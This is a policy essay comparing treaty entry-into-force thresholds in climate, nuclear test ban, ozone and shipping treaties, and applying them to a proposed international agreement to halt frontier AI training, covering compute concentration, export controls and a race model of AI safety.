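Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. Under Article 25, in the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, it could take effect only after at least 55 parties to the climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Only the industrialised countries accepted limits, which were meant to bring their overall emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, according to Article 3 in the copy published by the Parliament of Australia.

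The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once it was ratified by industrialized countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. A table in the conference report lists the share assigned to each country, including 36.1% for the United States, 17.4% for Russia, 8.5% for Japan and 2.1% for Australia. Blocking the 55% test took a share of more than 45%, so no country could do it alone.

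In March 2001, President George W. Bush said that the United States would not ratify. That removed 36.1% from the possible total, so any country or group with more than 8.9% could now prevent the treaty from taking effect. Russia had almost twice that. Japan's share was slightly too small to block the treaty alone, but it would have been enough if Australia, which also refused to ratify, had made its decision final earlier. Japan ratified in June 2002, the same month that the Australian government confirmed its refusal.

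The Kyoto Protocol met its test on the number of parties on 23 May 2002, when Iceland became the 55th state to ratify, according to the *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*. By the end of that year, the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for about 44% of the group's 1990 emissions. The protocol could not then take effect unless Russia ratified.

Russia could comply with the Kyoto Protocol without cutting emissions, because its limit was its 1990 level and its emissions had fallen by about a third since then as Soviet industry collapsed. It could also sell its unused allowance to other countries. Even so, Russia took more than three and a half years to ratify the treaty after the United States refused to.

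Russia made substantial gains before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol. At the end of 2001, the other governments roughly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004, the European Union settled its terms for Russian membership of the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that this would help Russia's decision on Kyoto. No government published a bargain linking the membership terms to ratification, though most observers assumed there was one. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, and the protocol entered into force 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

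The fixed base year strengthened Russia's hand. Its 17.4% described a Soviet economy that no longer existed, and a table with newer figures would have given it a smaller share. (Whether the share would have fallen far enough to remove the veto depends on how the other countries' emissions had changed.)

The Kyoto Protocol now has 192 parties. The United States signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Australia ratified it in December 2007, after a change of government.

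### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December 2015, has almost the same thresholds as Kyoto. UN Treaty Collection's *Paris Agreement* (2016) quotes Article 21, which requires 55 parties to the climate convention that account for "at least an estimated 55 per cent" of global greenhouse gas emissions. Unlike Kyoto's emissions threshold, this one also counts developing countries' emissions.

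When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the climate convention's secretariat had published each country's share of global emissions. It used the latest total each country had reported, according to Scoop's *Bringing the Paris Agreement into Force*. China's total was from 2005 and India's from 2000, so the shares understated what both countries were emitting by then. Governments accepted this, perhaps because they preferred a table with known faults to a dispute over new figures.

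China had 20.1% in that table and the United States 17.9%. Together they were short of the 45% needed to block the agreement, though they could have blocked it with Russia, which had 7.5%. Instead, both joined on 3 September 2016, adding 38 percentage points to the agreement's coverage.

On 21 September another 31 countries deposited their ratifications at a ceremony in New York. That brought the total to 60 countries with 47.5% of emissions (United Nations, 2016), which met the threshold for the number of countries but was 7.5 points short of the one for emissions. India added 4.1 points on 2 October. The European Parliament then approved ratification, which IISD's *A historic day as Paris Climate Agreement crosses a critical threshold* described as enabling entry into force that week. The European Union and several of its members deposited their ratifications on 5 October, which met the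 emissions threshold, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November.

No single country's ratification was essential, as Russia's had once been. If the Europeans had held back, Japan, Russia or several smaller emitters together could have supplied the missing 3.4 percentage points. The Europeans do not appear to have asked for anything in return. They had reason to hurry, since the first meeting of the parties was due in November and the European Union would have been embarrassed to attend as an observer.

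The Paris Agreement took effect quickly largely because it required little of its parties. Each government must submit an emissions target of its own choosing and report on it, but has no legal duty to reach it. This also allowed President Obama to accept the agreement on his own authority, without seeking a two-thirds vote in the Senate that he would not have won.

The timing of the American presidential election also helped bring the Paris Agreement into force. Donald Trump had promised to withdraw the United States, but once the agreement was in force, no party could give notice of withdrawal for three years. It took effect four days before the election on 8 November. The United States left under Trump, rejoined, and has since left again. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* listed 194 parties in June 2026, out of 198 parties to the underlying convention.

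### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The test ban treaty lists the states that must ratify it instead of setting a percentage. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that, under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. Those were the states that had nuclear power or research reactors when governments were negotiating the text, according to CTBTO's *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action for CTBT entry into* (2025). Any one of the 44, including Bangladesh or Peru, can therefore keep the treaty from taking effect.

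The clause met opposition during the negotiations. The Conference on Disarmament, which was negotiating the treaty, worked by consensus, and in 1996 India refused to let the draft go forward. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* gives two main reasons. India considered the entry clause unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, and it objected that the nuclear powers had not committed themselves to disarm by a set date. Several of those powers had wanted India, Pakistan and Israel on the list because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. With India on the list, the treaty could not take effect unless India ratified it, though India had already rejected it.

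Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it without consensus and did so on 10 September 1996. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and 35 have. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, with opponents citing doubts about verification and about keeping American warheads reliable without tests, according to the Sudanese news site Alnilin.

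Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow wanted the same status as the United States, which had said during Trump's first term that it would not seek to ratify. Kommersant counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The ratifying states have met every two years since 1999, fourteen times so far, to urge the others to ratify, but these meetings cannot shorten the list. The UN's disarmament chief warned in August 2026 that any return to testing could lead other states to test, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

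None of the nine states whose ratification the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still needs has had to bargain over it as Russia did over Kyoto. A concession to one of them would not bring the treaty into force unless the other eight also ratified, so nobody has much reason to offer one. The states that refuse to ratify have kept the legal freedom to test nuclear weapons, but North Korea is the only country to have done so this century.

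A percentage threshold would have brought the test ban treaty into force only if it had been low. The United States, China and India alone have 45.5% of world output at market exchange rates and 39.2% of the population. Under the specimen clause, which requires 75% of output and 65% of population, those three states' refusals would have been enough to keep the treaty out of force on either measure.

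### Ozone, ballast water and ship recycling

The Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a higher threshold than either climate treaty and stronger duties than most. Governments signed it on 16 September 1987. For it to take effect, UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16* required at least eleven ratifications, from states representing at least two thirds of estimated global consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) sets binding limits, which for the main group of chemicals require the parties eventually to cut consumption to half its 1986 level.

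The protocol also set a target date of 1 January 1989. It would take effect that day if states had met the conditions by then, and otherwise 90 days after they met them. They met the conditions in time, as a note in the copy of the treaty at qanoon.om confirms. The European Community and most of its larger members ratified in the second half of December 1988, which suggests that they treated the date as a deadline. None of the other seven treaties sets a calendar date for taking effect.

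No single country appears to have won concessions in return for letting the Montreal Protocol enter into force. The United States, the largest consumer of the chemicals it controlled, was one of the treaty's strongest supporters and ratified it in April 1988.

The two shipping conventions had the lowest thresholds but took much longer to enter into force. Ships take on ballast water to stay stable, and it can carry living organisms across oceans. In February 2004 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a convention to address this. The convention would take effect twelve months after 30 states with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage had joined.

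The Ballast Water Management Convention easily reached its required number of states, but reaching 35% of world merchant tonnage was harder. When 44 states had joined, they held only 32.89%, according to IMO. Finland's accession on 8 September 2016 brought the total to 52 parties and 35.1441%, as IMO (2016) announced, and the convention entered into force a year later. Finland, which has a small fleet, happened to be next, and no one has reported that it obtained anything for joining. Panama, with the world's largest registered fleet, joined the following month, and by spring 2017 the parties' share had risen to 65.18%, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Ballast Water Management Treaty Ratifications Boost*.

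The clause specifies no base year, at least in the wording reproduced in the legal database i-law, so the share could change as ships moved between national registers. The final share exceeded the threshold by less than a sixth of a percentage point.

The ship recycling convention, adopted in Hong Kong in May 2009, comes closest to the double threshold in structure. It covers both the states where ships are registered and the states where workers break them up. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* lists three conditions:

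- at least 15 states must ratify;
- their fleets must make up at least 40% of world tonnage;
- their yards must be able to recycle enough ships each year, measured by the best year in the past ten.

IMO's *Hong Kong Convention* requires the ratifying states to have ship-recycling capacity equal to at least 3% of their own combined fleets. The requirement therefore grows with every large fleet that joins. If the ratifying states hold 40% of world tonnage, the required capacity is 1.2% of the world fleet, and at 60% it is 1.8%. A country with many ships and no recycling yards helps meet the tonnage condition but makes the recycling condition harder to meet.

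Bangladesh and Liberia together met the remaining conditions for the Hong Kong Convention to take effect on 26 June 2023, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force*. Liberia has one of the largest fleets and Bangladesh one of the largest ship recycling industries, and probably neither would have been enough alone. The shipping news site gCaptain reported totals of 22 states, 45.81% of world tonnage and a recycling volume of 23.8 million gross tons. Under the convention's formula, that volume was 3.31% of the states' combined fleet tonnage, above the required 3%, or about 21.6 million gross tons.

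An IMO project with Norwegian funding had worked with Bangladesh to make its recycling yards safer, and the Hong Kong Convention gave the industry another 24 months to prepare before it entered into force on 26 June 2025. The European Union adopted its own ship recycling rules in 2013 without waiting for the convention to take effect, as Offshore Energy's *Global ship recycling rules go live with Hong Kong Convention* reported.

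### How long each treaty took

The waits below run from adoption or, for the trade agreements and the Montreal Protocol, from signature.

| Treaty | Condition | Start of wait | Condition met | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific successor | 6 of 11 signatories | Mar 2018 | Oct 2018 | Dec 2018 | 10 months |
| Paris | 55 parties, 55% of global emissions | Dec 2015 | Oct 2016 | Nov 2016 | 11 months |
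| Montreal | 11 ratifications, two thirds of 1986 consumption | Sep 1987 | By Jan 1989 | Jan 1989 | 15 months |
| Kyoto | 55 parties, 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | Dec 1997 | Nov 2004 | Feb 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Ballast water | 30 states, 35% of tonnage | Feb 2004 | Sep 2016 | Sep 2017 | 13 years 7 months |
| Ship recycling | 15 states, 40% of tonnage, recycling capacity | May 2009 | Jun 2023 | Jun 2025 | 16 years 1 month |
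| Trans-Pacific Partnership | 6 signatories, 85% of combined GDP | Feb 2016 | Never | Never | Replaced in 2018 |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | Sep 1996 | Not yet | Not yet | 30 years so far |

The Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the ballast water convention each reached the required number of states before the required share. Small states can ratify quickly, and each counts as much as a large one, so a minimum number of states rarely delays a treaty. A population threshold is more likely to cause delay because it requires large countries to join.

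### Why some waits were short

Eight famous treaties can disprove a simple rule or show that something is possible, but they cannot show how often thresholds fail. Some are famous because they were delayed, and a list of famous treaties is likely to omit those that met their thresholds without attracting attention. Eight cases are also too few to separate the effects of four or five possible causes.

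The height of the threshold does not by itself explain why some treaties waited so long to take effect. The ballast water and ship recycling conventions had the lowest thresholds, 35% and 40%, and the longest waits of any treaty that took effect. The Montreal Protocol required two thirds and took 15 months. Kyoto and Paris both required 55%, but Kyoto took eight times as long. The two most demanding conditions, 85% of GDP and all 44 listed states, are the only two that have never been met, so the level may matter a great deal near the top of the range. Drafters also choose the level with some idea of who will ratify. They can set a high threshold when a treaty has strong support, which would make high thresholds seem to cause less delay than they do.

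A treaty's entry into force can depend on whether an unwilling state holds a blocking share. The United States signed the test ban, Kyoto and the Trans-Pacific Partnership but ratified none of them. The test ban named the United States among the states that had to ratify, and the trade agreement could be blocked by 15% of the signatories' combined GDP, of which the United States had 60%. Neither took effect. Blocking Kyoto required more than 45% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and the United States had 36%, so the treaty took effect without it, after a delay and concessions to Russia. Under the specimen clause, the United States would have a veto if output were measured at market exchange rates but not at PPP, so the choice of measure decides which of these precedents applies.

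When a few states hold much of the total that a threshold counts, a treaty takes effect sooner if those states are willing to join and later if they are reluctant. The Paris Agreement took effect sooner because two willing governments, which together accounted for 38% of the world's emissions, could join on the same day.

The shipping conventions don't fit this account. Blocking a 35% test takes more than 65% of world tonnage, which no government or plausible alliance had. Many governments just didn't join the ballast water convention for a decade. Most ships would need new treatment equipment, and according to IMO, shipowners and others had worried about whether enough approved systems would be available. A state without a veto can still contribute to a very long delay if dozens of others also hold off.

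Strong obligations are a plausible cause of delay in that case and in Kyoto's, and weak ones surely helped Paris. Montreal is the counterexample, since its parties accepted a binding cut of half and still ratified quickly. The burden was smaller than that figure suggests, because a handful of companies made the chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and the largest consumers expected to gain more from protecting the ozone layer than they would spend. In the ten-state model's terms, the cost *c* was low relative to the benefit *b*. But a low cost does not guarantee quick ratification. Kyoto required almost nothing of Russia, which still waited until the other governments had made concessions.

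A treaty on frontier AI would probably require more of its parties than any of these treaties did. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up refrigerants and spray propellants they could replace, but a government that halts its leading AI companies has no substitute to offer them.

Political will at adoption is the hardest explanation to test, because people tend to infer it from whether the treaty took effect. The number of states that sign on the first day is at least a separate measure. The Paris Agreement had a record 175. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had 71, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and it is still not in force. Broad early enthusiasm evidently does not last by itself. In the United States, the support that counted came from one administration and ended with a Senate vote or an election.

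This makes it valuable to meet a threshold quickly. Unlike the trade agreement, Montreal and Paris each entered into force while the American president who had negotiated it was still in office. Popular treaties may simply enter into force faster, in which case the timing doesn't explain their success. But a treaty that takes eight years to meet its threshold will have to survive at least one change of American president, whatever its merits.

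### What the shares measured

Most of these clauses measured the activity that the treaty regulated. Kyoto and Paris counted emissions, Montreal counted consumption of the controlled chemicals, and the ballast water convention counted the tonnage of the ships that would have to treat their water. The ship recycling convention counted both the ships and the capacity of the yards. Meeting such a threshold therefore brought a known share of the problem under the treaty. When Kyoto entered into force, for example, its industrialised parties had produced about 62% of all industrialised countries' 1990 emissions.

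The nuclear test ban instead used possession of a reactor as a rough sign of capability. A state with a research reactor, such as Peru, could still be far from building a nuclear weapon, but a state with no reactor was unlikely to build a weapon soon. The list of states that had to ratify therefore included every likely tester, along with many states that had no intention of testing.

Of the eight treaties, only the Trans-Pacific Partnership used GDP, which suits a trade agreement because larger economies offer larger markets. None used population, and none used GDP to decide when to restrain a dangerous technology. For AI, the nearest equivalent to tonnage or emissions would be a state's share of the world's advanced computing capacity. The best practical reason to use output instead is that governments publish it every year, while they mostly conceal or don't know their computing capacity.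 But a treaty could then meet its output threshold without covering the same proportion of frontier AI development. Kyoto's drafters did not face this problem because their threshold measured carbon dioxide emissions directly.

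## Competitive pressure and the states that stay outside

A country's output is a poor guide to how much frontier AI it can build, so the case for an output test depends on competition between companies and on how governments act when they expect that competition.

If some states halt frontier training and others don't, companies in the states that halt keep selling their existing models while companies elsewhere improve theirs and win customers. Those customers attract investors, and then some engineers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects companies that lose business this way to lobby their governments against joining. Companies in states that haven't joined will lobby too, because they could make huge profits from a more capable system and wouldn't have to pay for the damage if it caused a catastrophe. A government can predict this before it ratifies, so it may refuse a partial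 halt even if it would welcome a worldwide one.

A high output threshold limits how much of the world economy can remain outside when the halt begins. If the parties have 75% of output, a company that moves to a non-party has at most a quarter of the world economy to sell to and borrow from. Few investors would fund a multi-billion-dollar training run on those terms. This makes the outsiders less of a threat, so governments have less reason to fear joining.

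This works only if the parties close their markets to AI companies in non-parties. AI services travel over the internet, so these companies could otherwise still sell to customers in Paris or Tokyo and raise money there. The specimen clause doesn't ban this, so the treaty would need to do so elsewhere in its text. Engineers who move to non-parties are a harder problem. The MIRI team points out that few people can advance frontier AI, and that even a handful who relocated could greatly strengthen a programme outside the treaty. Non-parties with a quarter of the world economy could afford to employ all of them.

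Economists call the movement of restricted activity, people or equipment from parties to non-parties "leakage". In climate policy, leakage usually cancels part of what the parties achieve. It could cancel everything an AI treaty achieves if the danger comes from the single most capable system and a company builds that system in a non-party state.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models competitive pressure as a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

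A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has now added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

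*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or complete safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Disaster when *e* = 1 | Disaster when *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

A team that insists on complete safety usually loses. With two teams and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5. If one chose complete safety (*s* = 1) instead, it would win only when its capability exceeded its rival's by more than 0.5, which happens one time in eight.

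The table treats every team as equally likely to win. On that assumption, wide participation seems to help even when some developers stay out. If ten teams were racing and a treaty stopped eight of them, the chance of disaster at *e* = 1 would fall from 90% to 50%. In another version of the model, all the teams know one another's capabilities and the most capable one always wins. That team chooses *s* = Δ/*e* (up to a maximum of 1), where Δ is its lead over the second team, because at that level the second team no longer gains by taking more risks to overtake it. A treaty that stopped only the third team and those below it would leave both Δ and the chance of disaster unchanged.

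By this reasoning, an output threshold reduces the pressure to cut corners only if it brings in at least one of the leading developers. (The model is very simple. It has one winner and no governments or customers, and any team that wants a completely safe AI can build one.)

### Where the computing power is

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the United States had about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in March 2025, and China had 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be important in supercomputing, had marginal shares. The dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, though Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative.

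Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, has newer figures based on customs records. It announced on 27 October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the results, and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, gives them by year. The American share of new compute was 60–63% between 2022 and 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number over the whole period, but many were less powerful models.

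Developers are concentrated in the same two countries. The United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models, according to a chart Poleg drew from Epoch's database of notable models, with data to August 2026. American developers are far ahead commercially. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

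Making the chips depends on even fewer places. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

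An output test gives the Netherlands and Taiwan almost no weight, since together they produce about 2% of world output. It also puts China much closer to the United States than a measure of compute would, and ahead if output is measured at purchasing power parity.

### A treaty in force without the United States

The mismatch matters most when output is measured at PPP, because the United States then cannot keep the specimen clause from being met. The table shows two coalitions that would pass both tests without the United States.

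| Coalition | Output, PPP | Population | AI compute since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state except the United States | 85.4% | 95.8% | About 28% |
| The same, without Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 76.2% | 92.0% | Less than 28% |

(Both rows count Taiwan's output, about 1% of the world total under PPP. The second coalition would still pass without it, but only just.)

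Either treaty would stop frontier training in China and Europe but leave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta free to continue. These companies would no longer have Chinese rivals, but they would still compete with one another. If data centres in the party states sold their idle chips to American buyers, the treaty might even speed up frontier training.

Neither coalition is likely to form. China would have to accept a halt that did not bind the United States, and if output is measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), China and India could together prevent such a halt from taking effect. But drafters shouldn't rely on another government's good sense to prevent a result that the text allows. Measuring output at market exchange rates would narrowly rule out that result for now.

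### Adding a compute test

The most direct fix is to add a third test to those for output and population, requiring the parties to hold a set share of the world's AI compute. The United States has 72% of that compute, so by staying out it could keep the treaty from taking effect under any threshold above 28%. China has about 10%, so it could do this only if the threshold were above about 90%, and at that level any other group of states with slightly more than a tenth could also block the treaty.

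A treaty that required its parties to hold 75% of the world's compute could not take effect without the United States, but it could without China. This is unlikely to change soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will own around 15% of compute, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, which leaves 69% for the United States.

Nobody knows China's present share of AI compute accurately. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because information about them is limited. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses two separate methods and arrives at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips with both. The AI Index puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have about 16% instead of 10%. The two totals may describe different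 dates, and ChinaTalk considers its estimate reliable only to within a factor of ten. If a treaty's threshold were 85%, China would have a veto with a 16% share but not with 10%.

The treaty would also have to say which country each chip counts towards. Chinese companies rent about a fifth of China's compute from data centres abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A count by location would credit those chips to countries such as Malaysia. A count by ownership would credit the United States with chips in other countries. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it is abroad. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Counting by ownership would also let a government raise or lower its share by arranging the sale of a data centre,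 without moving any chips.

Compute shares also go out of date quickly. Quarterly sales of new AI computing capacity double every nine months, or grow about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued and no chips wore out, 60% of the world's compute at any time would be less than a year old. Three years after governments signed the treaty, a table of shares compiled at signing would cover only about 6% of the world's compute. The treaty would need new figures at least once a year, from companies and governments that have reasons to hide them.

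Giving compute a political value creates a further risk, because a government that wanted a veto could gain one by building data centres, the activity the treaty is meant to restrain. Publishing accurate shares might also encourage outsiders to take more risks. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities are always the safest, though the effect can be small. With five teams and *e* and *μ* both at 1, full information raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 83%.

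### Naming the states that must join

In addition to the two shares, the clause could list specific states that must ratify, which requires no statistics. If the list named the United States and China, each would have a permanent veto over the treaty taking effect, regardless of changes in exchange rates or chip sales.

Each state added to the list of required parties can demand concessions or stall, as with the 44 states named in the nuclear test ban treaty. Negotiators may still want to add states, because Taiwan and the Netherlands control crucial parts of the supply chain, South Korea makes the memory, and several other governments would consider it an insult to be left off. A list of two is less vulnerable, though either power could still keep the treaty from taking effect.

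If the only condition for the treaty to take effect is that the listed states ratify it, their companies can easily evade it by opening laboratories in unlisted states. Also requiring set shares of world output and population makes this harder, because fewer large economies are left outside. A list also becomes outdated if a third country takes the lead in AI. Drafters could have the parties review the names every few years until the treaty takes effect, but a state about to be added might refuse, and one about to be dropped would lose its veto.

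### Counting chip-making supply

The third option is to require that the parties control most of the supply of inputs to AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* already converts chip volumes into the amounts of high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and logic wafers needed to make them. A treaty could require the parties to control 75% of the supply of each, and perhaps of lithography machines.

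A supply test would create a different set of vetoes. The Netherlands could block any test on extreme ultraviolet machines, and Taiwan could block any realistic test on wafers. Taiwan could probably block one on packaging too, since nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged there (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). South Korea could probably block a test on memory. China would have no veto. Taiwan may not be able to ratify at all. A strict supply test could then never be met unless the drafters counted Taiwan's factories under a special arrangement that Beijing would accept.

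Companies often have their factories in other countries, so this count would cause arguments too. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies have their headquarters with where production takes place. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production and operations in Switzerland are linked to only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, and production and operations in Vietnam to four. Neither a headquarters nor a production site proves that the country's government controls the activity.

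Chip supply is harder to fake than compute because there are few factories and each takes years to build. The main way around the test is to stockpile chips before the treaty takes effect. The test would become outdated if China or anyone else learned to make the same chipmaking equipment, which the MIRI team thinks is happening only slowly. Epoch AI says that without access to foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

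| Repair | Who gains a veto | How states could evade it | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 75% | United States | Renting abroad, moving ownership, hiding chips | Yearly growth in new chips |
| Required states | Each state on the list | Moving laboratories to unlisted states | A new leading developer |
| Chip-making supply, 75% of each input | Netherlands, Taiwan, probably South Korea | Stockpiling before entry into force | New factories or chip designs elsewhere |

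Naming only the United States and China as required parties seems the best of the three options. The treaty then can't take effect without the two countries that have most of the leading developers, and the output threshold limits how much of the world market can stay outside. Measures of compute and chip supply fit better in the treaty's obligations, where inspectors can update the figures, than in the entry-into-force clause, which a depositary applies only once.

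### Keeping chips and expertise from outsiders

The MIRI team does not expect every state to join its proposed agreement, so the agreement is meant to make frontier training very difficult for non-parties. The parties would refuse to export AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties, gather their own chips into monitored clusters, and check that nobody outside was using those clusters remotely. Chips fail and become obsolete, so a non-party that couldn't replace its chips would gradually lose them.

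American controls on sales to China, an example of such a policy in practice, have had mixed results. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips to China up to the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Malaysia appears to be one route. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

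Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. On 16 November 2026 the United States issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. According to ChinaTalk, rented chips then made up roughly a third of the compute China could use for its most advanced models. ChinaTalk also doubts that the US Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

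American export controls on chips have had some effect. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. A treaty that included both the United States and China would be easier to enforce than today's controls, because the remaining outsiders would be smaller and no major chip-maker would have a motive to supply them. If China stayed out, the parties would rely on much the same controls that smugglers and rental companies have already found ways around.

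Non-parties could get money and expertise from treaty members as well as chips, so the MIRI draft forbids parties, and their citizens and companies, to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. A French engineer who moved to a non-party to work on superintelligence could face arrest on returning to France. The parties would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire. Whistleblowers who reported hidden projects would be protected.

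These rules would probably deter most established companies, but they would be much harder to enforce against individuals, who can leave with what they know and may never return. The ban on teaching and publishing could also restrict ordinary computer science unless the drafters defined banned research very narrowly.

The draft's most disputed provision would allow the parties to go further against any state that seemed close to superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. The measures begin with sanctions and could end with seizing or destroying hardware. A treaty can't bind a state that hasn't consented to it, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Supporters would have to argue that building superintelligence amounts to an attack on everyone else, a claim many governments would reject.

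### Rewards, import bans and tariffs

A state is less likely to stay outside if membership brings benefits it can't get elsewhere. In the ten-state example with competition, a state gets 8 by staying out of a treaty that eight others have joined, and 5.5 by joining. Any combination of rewards and penalties worth more than 2.5 would change its choice.

The main reward in the MIRI plan is access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses, such as medical research. Richer parties would also give poorer ones technical help and pay more of the monitoring costs. These benefits would appeal to a country with few chips but mean little to one that already had large data centres, and less each year if companies outside the treaty were selling better models than it allowed its parties to use.

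Parties would also ban imports of AI services from non-parties. The argument for an output threshold needs this ban, because without it outsiders could still sell to the parties' 75% of the world economy. Governments could enforce the ban against large companies, which need local offices and bank accounts. They would have more trouble with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The ban would become less popular over time, as businesses in party states saw foreign competitors using more capable systems.

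William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, modelled a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulation of 15 regions, no club that made more than minimal emissions cuts was stable without a penalty. When the target price was $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of a few per cent brought nearly every region in. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside.

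A treaty to halt frontier training is more like the $100 club, because it requires a great deal of its parties. Suppose a non-party sells goods worth a fifth of its output to the parties and faces a 5% tariff. Even if its exporters absorb the whole tariff, the country loses about 1% of its output. A government that expected AI to add a percentage point to annual growth would recover the loss in a year and gain from then on. Tariffs might persuade countries with modest AI ambitions, but they wouldn't stop a country that thought it could win the AI race, though denying that country chips would hurt it far more.

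Penalties and thresholds reinforce each other. Three parties with a tenth of world output could put little pressure on outside states with a tariff, but parties with 75% could close most of the world's markets to them on the day the treaty took effect. Governments that saw the threshold approaching would have a reason to join before that day.

### Cost, retaliation and better algorithms

All of these measures cost the parties something. Chip companies lose customers, consumers pay the tariffs, and monitoring non-parties is expensive, especially for the first few members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its proposed halt would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Each party also has a reason to leave enforcement to the others. A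 Malaysian data centre that quietly rents chips to an outsider keeps all the profit, while all the parties share the added danger.

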